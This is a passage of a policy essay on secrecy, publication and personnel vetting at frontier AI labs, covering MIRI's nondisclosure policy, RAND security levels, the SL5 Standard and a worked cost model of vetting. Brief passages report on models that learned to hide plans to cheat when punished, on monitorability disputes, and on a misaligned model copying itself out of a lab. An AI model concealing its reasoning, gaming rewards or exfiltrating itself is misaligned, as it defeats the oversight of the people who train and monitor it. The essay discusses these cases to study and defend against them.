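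The rule has an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can still impose other controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterward of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. Harold Relyea, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, thought the directive reflected the Corson report only imperfectly, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Defense Department has nonetheless reaffirmed the directive in a memorandum, which the Association of American Universities reproduces on its page *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

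### Drawing the line in AI

NSDD-189 doesn't cover most of the frontier labs' research, because the labs pay for it themselves and keep much of it proprietary. It does cover federally funded AI research at universities. The Corson panel's four conditions are more useful for judging the labs' work, but the results are mixed. AI develops rapidly, and a lab can use a new training method within months. The methods are dual-use, and much of their value lies in knowing how to carry them out. It is often hard to predict whether one method would give a rival country a significant military advantage. The last condition often fails, because Chinese companies publish good methods of their own. Anyone who applied the 1982 test strictly would leave a lot of AI research open for that reason alone.

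Safety research would be hard to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into useful commercial assistants. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that knowledge meant for defense can also help attackers, as when they learn from a detection system's design how to evade it.

Judging each result by what a reader could do with it seems more practical than classifying whole fields of research. For example, the finding that OpenAI's agents fixated on impossible tasks would help another lab's safety team a lot but its training team very little. A full description of how OpenAI trained those agents to persist would help both teams. OpenAI could publish the finding without the code and exact settings, or share the details with a few safety researchers at other labs. Someone still has to estimate the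 benefits and harms, and a company will tend to overestimate the harm of publishing results that embarrass it.

### A safety institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided that it often couldn't tell in advance which of its ideas were safe to share. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

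MIRI was looking for clearer basic concepts for thinking about advanced AI. One earlier result was logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares thought that some safety ideas would be harmless to publish, that others might lead to more capable AI years later, and that nobody could reliably tell which kind they had. He compared the harmless kind to interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, and the risky kind to probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the machine learning that can.

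Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. Some researchers had been avoiding promising ideas because they worried about where publication might lead, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The evidence for this is MIRI staff's own accounts of the retreats. The Corson panel held almost the opposite view, that openness fosters creativity, though both could be right about different stages of research. Soares added that outsiders had gained little from the institute's early ideas and that explaining them took time. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

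Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI told her and her colleagues not even to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because discussing the question could make it arrive sooner. She links the atmosphere at and around the institute to a severe mental health crisis in 2017.

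Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so her account describes earlier rules. Soares replied that she was honestly reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. His examples concerned other subjects, and his reply did not address the rule against asking. Other critics attributed her crisis to a different cause, which she disputed in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*. Outsiders can't determine the cause, but they can still judge the rule. If the rule worked as she describes, it deprived researchers of the free discussion among colleagues that was supposed to be an advantage of closed research, and it relied on one executive to recognize which projects were connected, much as the army relied on its officers at Oak Ridge to know who needed to hear about neutrons.

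In December 2020, MIRI announced that its leaders thought the research program behind the policy had largely failed. That doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since most attempts to build new foundations for a field fail. But MIRI has released few details of what its researchers tried, so another group could easily spend years on the same ideas.

In 2024, MIRI prioritized policy, communications and technical governance research over technical alignment research. Its communications team described the aim, in a recap of that year, as persuading policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is a large change for an institute that told its supporters in 2018 that it was not doing outreach, but it isn't an admission that the old policy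 was wrong, because someone can warn the public about a technology without revealing technical ideas that would help to build it.

### What labs publish and withhold now

The leading American labs now publish quite a lot about how their models misbehave, but much less about how they train them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but hid its raw reasoning and did not publish its training method or data. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method and the weights of a comparable model, but not its training data. Despite OpenAI's secrecy, every competitor could therefore read a workable version of the general approach about four months after o1's release.

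Google DeepMind, long one of the most open labs, has also become more cautious. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo is fairly mild if it only delays publication of a training method, but one employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had also stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. If so, restrictions meant to protect methods also kept customers and safety researchers from seeing a comparison they would have wanted.

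Publication of safety findings has declined less. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that punishing a model for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and keep cheating. OpenAI published this even though it is partly advice about training, which any lab that trains reasoning models can use. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI's 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident was detailed about the agents' behavior but not about their training.

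This division does not hold in cases like the dispute over the Astra model, where outsiders would need to know about a training secret to judge whether anyone can still monitor the model. Labs also withhold information that has little to do with training. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. A rival could not use some of this information, such as a count of harmful uses, to build a better model.

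California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These rules apply only to the documents that the law requires, so a lab doesn't have to explain a decision to block a research paper.

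## Designs between full clearance and ordinary hiring

Whatever a lab decides not to publish, it still has to entrust to somebody. It could demand a government clearance from every researcher or just call a few references, but most serious proposals fall between these extremes. Four designs cover most of the debate:

- government clearances for all core staff
- vetting graded by role, with deeper checks for people who have more dangerous access
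- technical controls that leave few people able to do great harm alone
- a short list of closely guarded secrets, with everything else open

### RAND's five security levels

Most of these proposals borrow their vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues tried to give AI developers and policymakers a shared language. It means little to call a lab "secure" without saying against whom. They therefore defined five classes of attacker and five matching security levels:

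| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
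| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A lab at levels one to four can "likely" stop the matching attacker, but the definition of level five, the highest, requires only that someone could plausibly claim the lab can do so.

Level three covers both insiders and crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. An engineer who takes files to his next job falls at this level. An employee recruited and directed by a foreign intelligence service presumably belongs at level four or five, since the service supplies money and tools.

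Vetting deals with only some of the ways to steal from a lab. In RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack. Only seven, including bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a job candidate, work mainly through people. Still, the experts they consulted considered this group the most worrying.

### Clearances for all core staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay made the best-known case for clearances. A September 2025 article on ClearanceJobs goes further and describes a hypothetical government program in which cleared data scientists and engineers build and guard the models. The site's business depends on people with clearances, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

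This design would protect everything the core staff know, including training methods. It also has the biggest drawbacks. The lab would lose most of its foreign researchers, wait about eight months for each Top Secret clearance, and give officials the power to end a critic's career.

Even RAND's strictest benchmark calls for less than full clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect government-standard vetting at the top two levels, but their detailed lists include cleared staff only at level five and only for specific methods, and they would accept "an equivalent verification process". Level three includes screening of new hires and software that looks for unusual behavior. Level four adds travel rules, reporting of relationships, and compulsory vacations, which can expose someone whose scheme needs daily attention. A lab could therefore do a lot to guard against insiders before it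 needed anyone to hold a clearance.

### Five tiers in the SL5 Standard

The most detailed plan for grading staff comes from the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. The group wants labs to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the institute, predicts that on the current path, labs will probably not reach that level before AI can automate AI research.

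In March 2026 the group completed a first draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which it released more widely in May. The draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, though it notes that this does not mean they endorse all of it. It gives every position in a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5:

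| Tier | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with more frequent rescreening as tiers rise | The same |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and her references | Also giving notice of travel and accepting two-person approval |
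| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from monitoring also triggers a new screening. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal record checks at the lowest level to close observation of what custodians do on protected systems. People can start work during vetting if the lab limits the risk in other ways.

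The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire but checked only against sources a company may lawfully use. Everyone fills it in, including people at SenL-1. That seems excessive for a recruiter or an accountant, and it would leave the lab with thousands of files on its employees' private lives. A weight custodian is also rescreened only five months sooner than an accountant.

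A larger problem is that the top tier might not stay small. The draft standard puts its protected network inside "Red Zones", shielded rooms that only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Two authorized people must be present at all times. But developers also build and train models on this network, and every terminal has to be in a Red Zone. A lab that followed the draft literally would have to put most of its model developers in the top tier or have them escorted all day.

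SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working version of the screening rule updated in June 2026, is narrower. It applies to people who can enter the "weight enclaves", the isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models, without an escort, and it requires vetting in proportion to their access. It describes two routes for this vetting. Under a formal partnership, the government would investigate people and decide whom to trust, which gives the strongest assurance but may need a new law. The government's rules on rechecking people, which now mostly require continuous vetting, would then apply. Under the private route, the lab uses the five tiers without waiting for the government, although government information would help greatly.

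Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the private route can ever be good enough for level five, how to screen foreign citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equal standard, and how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow.

Private vetting alone is probably not enough against a state willing to spend a billion dollars, because a company can't see what intelligence agencies know about a candidate. Even agencies with full access to those files cleared Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, so asking how much damage one wrongly trusted person could do may be more useful. The draft partly reflects this view when it calls two-person approval particularly important because of the limits of private vetting.

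### Technology control plans

Contributors to Just Security propose another graded system, based on export law. Every frontier lab would need a technology control plan if its foreign staff might see controlled information. The plan sets out in writing who may access export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Semiconductor and aerospace companies have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

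AI labs would have to adapt the information security part. A model's outputs can themselves be controlled information, so labs would log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, as well as who opens which file.

The depth of vetting would depend on access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and go through continuous vetting, with criteria adapted from SEAD 4.

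The review of foreign contacts is based on a provision in the rules for military technology that, in certain cases, does not rule out access on nationality alone. The employer looks for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern: regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business ties, or other conduct that suggests technology might end up there. For example, a rule based on nationality would flag an engineer who is a Chinese citizen but has not been back in eight years and has no business there. A review of contacts would instead flag a Canadian engineer who advises a startup in Shenzhen and flies there every month, which seems right.

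The review could still act as a nationality rule in practice. Most Chinese citizens have relatives in China, and a weekly call to a parent there counts as continuing contact with a Chinese national. The reviewer would need instructions to treat a retired parent differently from an official or an investor.

A lab's own vetting also cannot replace an export license, so Just Security's contributors accept that labs may still have to keep some people out of tests designed to produce weapons information. They think a plan would limit this exclusion to a few roles, a big improvement on an order like the Commerce Department's June letter, which covered every foreign person.

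### The government's offer of help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, offers willing companies help with personnel vetting, which could supply some of what private vetting lacks. It gave the agencies involved, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days to develop partnerships with companies, a period that ended in early October. The memorandum doesn't specify what the vetting help would be. It could mean searching intelligence files for a candidate's name, or only training a lab's investigators.

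The government has worked closely with labs since then, at least on their models. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary testing program, though its deputy director did not name the participating companies. The same month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described confidential work on safety measures. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei does not mention personnel vetting, but given this secrecy and the classified annex that the memorandum called for, agencies could be helping labs vet people without outsiders knowing.

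Labs might find the help hard to refuse, because the officials advising them about staff would also be their customers and test their models, and the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. If those officials wrongly advised against an employee, the employee could not use the memorandum to challenge them because, as is standard in presidential directives, it creates no rights enforceable in court. Labs or Congress would have to provide another way to challenge the advice.

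### Leaving few people able to do harm alone

Technical controls make it less important to judge people correctly. In 2024, RAND listed reducing the number of people authorized to access model weights among the steps labs could take right away. The SL5 Standard goes much further. It would require at least two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, which a lab could enforce by splitting a cryptographic key between them. It would also allow only tested and signed code to run inside the enclaves that hold the weights.

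If one custodian in a thousand is disloyal, and the lab pairs custodians at random, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is about one in a million. The real protection is weaker, because a foreign service can recruit two people who work together, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

The standard also limits how fast data can physically leave an enclave, though it does not specify a rate. At a hypothetical 10 kilobytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than three years, but a two-page description of a training method could be copied within a second or two. The limit therefore protects model weights very well but does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets.

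The main drawback is slower research. Staff could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. This would be a serious burden for interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, often for safety research, and need direct access to its weights. Training one model across several sites might also become impractical if large transfers had to travel on encrypted disks. Nobody seems to know how large these effects would be. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for prospective research trainees, lists measuring researchers' productivity on an isolated network among the work still to do. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strict measures were expensive, but not on whether they were worth it.

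These controls also work on AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself as an insider threat. Background checks can't help with that threat, but a limit on outgoing data works whether the sender is a person or a model.

### Keeping only a few secrets

A lab could also reserve strict protection for a few things, such as the weights of its best models, the keys that protect them, unfixed security flaws and perhaps two or three training methods. It would publish the rest or at least let its staff discuss it freely. No major proposal for AI labs takes exactly this form, but several people have argued for parts of it. The Corson panel wanted controls on university research only if strict conditions were met, and Daniel Kokotajlo wants the public to know what advanced systems can do without asking labs to publish their weights.

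This design interferes least with recruitment, whistleblowing and outside scrutiny, because only a few dozen people might need deep vetting. However, rivals get everything it doesn't protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that labs can rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels", because the most valuable methods are often easy to pass on. A lab may also not know which method matters until a competitor has used it.

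Their objection applies much more to methods than to weights. They suggest that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its methods at level two. Such a lab would be close to this design, although it could still keep its methods confidential.

### A lab of 4,000 people

Comparing these designs means putting their gains and costs in the same unit, and nobody has the data to do this properly. The following example uses a fictional lab, and every number in it is invented. The lab sorts its staff by how much harm one person could do:

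- 40 weight custodians, who could copy the best model or disable the system that monitors it
- 360 core researchers, who know the most important training methods
- 1,600 other technical staff, who know parts of the work
- 2,000 people in sales, law, finance and similar jobs

Suppose the lab has one harmful leak a year on average and everyone is equally likely to cause it. Each person then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year. Deep vetting, which resembles a clearance investigation but admits foreign citizens, prevents one leak in five.

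One job in five opens up each year, and the vetting drives away a tenth of the people the lab wanted. Hiring the next-best candidate instead costs the lab $2 million for a custodian or core researcher, and the wait for vetting costs $100,000 per opening. These figures are $500,000 and $50,000 for other technical staff, and $100,000 and $10,000 for everyone else.

Without vetting, one in 100 technical employees and one in 1,000 others would give a serious safety warning each year. Vetting prevents a tenth of these warnings, and each lost warning costs $10 million.

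The yearly results of vetting everyone deeply, in millions of dollars, are:

| Group | Harm of one leak | Loss avoided | Hires lost | Delay | Warnings lost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight custodians | 20,000 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +37.2 |
| Core researchers | 1,000 | 18 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 | −7.2 |
| Other technical staff | 50 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | −44 |
| Everyone else | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −9.8 |

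Vetting everyone deeply leaves the lab about $24 million a year worse off, while vetting only the custodians gains it $37 million. If a lighter check that carefully verifies identity and requires staff to report outside jobs were half as effective at a quarter of the cost, it would gain $2.7 million among the core researchers but still lose $10 million among the other technical staff. On these numbers, the lab does best by varying the depth of its vetting by role.

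The general rule is simple. Let *h* be the yearly chance that a person causes a leak, *r* the share of leaks that vetting prevents, *H* the harm of one leak, and *c* the yearly cost of vetting per person. Vetting a group is worthwhile if

***h* × *r* × *H* > *c***

For custodians and core researchers, *c* is $70,000, so deep vetting pays when one leak would cost more than $1.4 billion. It doesn't pay for core researchers if a stolen method costs $1 billion, but that result is quite fragile. It reverses if the method costs $1.5 billion, or if vetting prevents 30% of leaks instead of 20%. Someone who thinks a stolen method could decide a race between countries will want to vet all core researchers, and the example doesn't show that this is wrong.

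A citizenship requirement makes vetting core researchers harder to justify. Suppose the vetting is a government clearance and 40% of the core researchers the lab wants to hire are foreign citizens. The lab would then lose about 33 core research hires a year instead of seven, and vetting would have to prevent 86% of leaks to be worthwhile. Clearances for the custodians would still be worthwhile, since the lab hires only eight a year.

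Good technical controls make vetting less valuable. If two-person approval and limits on outgoing data prevented 90% of weight thefts, they would save $180 million a year before counting their own cost. Deep vetting of the custodians would then save only another $4 million and cost $2.8 million. If the controls prevented more than 93% of thefts, the vetting would cost more than it saved. A lab without such controls has the most need for vetting, but it should probably fund the controls first.

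Openness can have a similar effect. If the lab published enough of its methods that a leak by a core researcher would do only $200 million of harm, even the light check would cost more than it saved. The example leaves out what the lab would lose by publishing.

The value of a safety warning may be the most important assumption. If each lost warning costs $10 million, lost warnings hardly affect the result for custodians. But a warning might be the only thing that stops a lab from releasing a dangerous model, and if the average lost warning cost more than $940 million, deep vetting would do net harm even among custodians. Anyone who believes that stolen weights could cause a catastrophe has reason to worry that an ignored safety problem could too. Protecting whistleblowers therefore helps make vetting worthwhile, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at level two, before any formal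 screening of new hires.

The example also assumes that custodians are no more likely than salespeople to cause a leak. Foreign intelligence services will presumably try hardest to recruit the people with the best access, which would strengthen the case for vetting custodians and weaken it for everyone else.

### Safeguards for the people vetted

A graded system gives managers a new way to sideline someone, since they can move her to a lower tier without firing her. The system needs rules that make this power hard to abuse.

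A lab should publish its criteria and give anyone it refuses the reasons in writing, as the government does in its Statement of Reasons. This is difficult when the reason is an agency's secret advice, because the lab may not know the evidence behind it. An outside reviewer with a clearance could examine that evidence and tell the person as much as possible. The ODNI standards require federal vetting staff to treat people "with fairness, dignity, and respect", and agencies that advise labs should follow the same rule.

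A person should also make the final decision. AI labs will be tempted to use their own models to search for foreign ties, as the Pentagon is doing with professors it funds. In Sternstein (2026), *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, experts warned that AI may misinterpret research partnerships and so miss real espionage unless humans make the final decision. Such errors could also count against innocent researchers.

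Like a whistleblower, the employee needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the lab who can overturn the decision, and she should keep her pay until the appeal is decided.

The lab should use what it learns from vetting only for decisions about access. A manager needs to know that an employee may enter the enclave, but not that the employee is in debt or once saw a psychiatrist. Federal contractors already have to treat SF-86 answers this way. A lab could also collect less information by not requiring the long form for its lowest tiers. It could delete old answers too, since a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to steal them.

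An independent auditor should compare refusal rates by nationality. If a lab refuses 12% of candidates born in China and 1% of those born in the United States, prejudice could explain the gap, but so could real differences in foreign contacts. To investigate, the auditor could remove names and birthplaces from a sample of files, leave in the conduct and contacts, and have a second reviewer decide them again. The audit should also cover delays and withdrawn applications, because a lab can avoid recording a refusal by leaving a file open until the candidate takes another job.

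Executives should go through the same checks as anyone with equal power to do harm. A chief executive may have no password to the weights but can order a custodian to make an exception, and probably meets more foreign officials and investors than any researcher does. A review of substantive contacts should examine those meetings more closely than an engineer's parents. The board, or an outside reviewer it appoints, would have to decide the chief executive's case, because a security officer can't safely refuse someone who can fire him.
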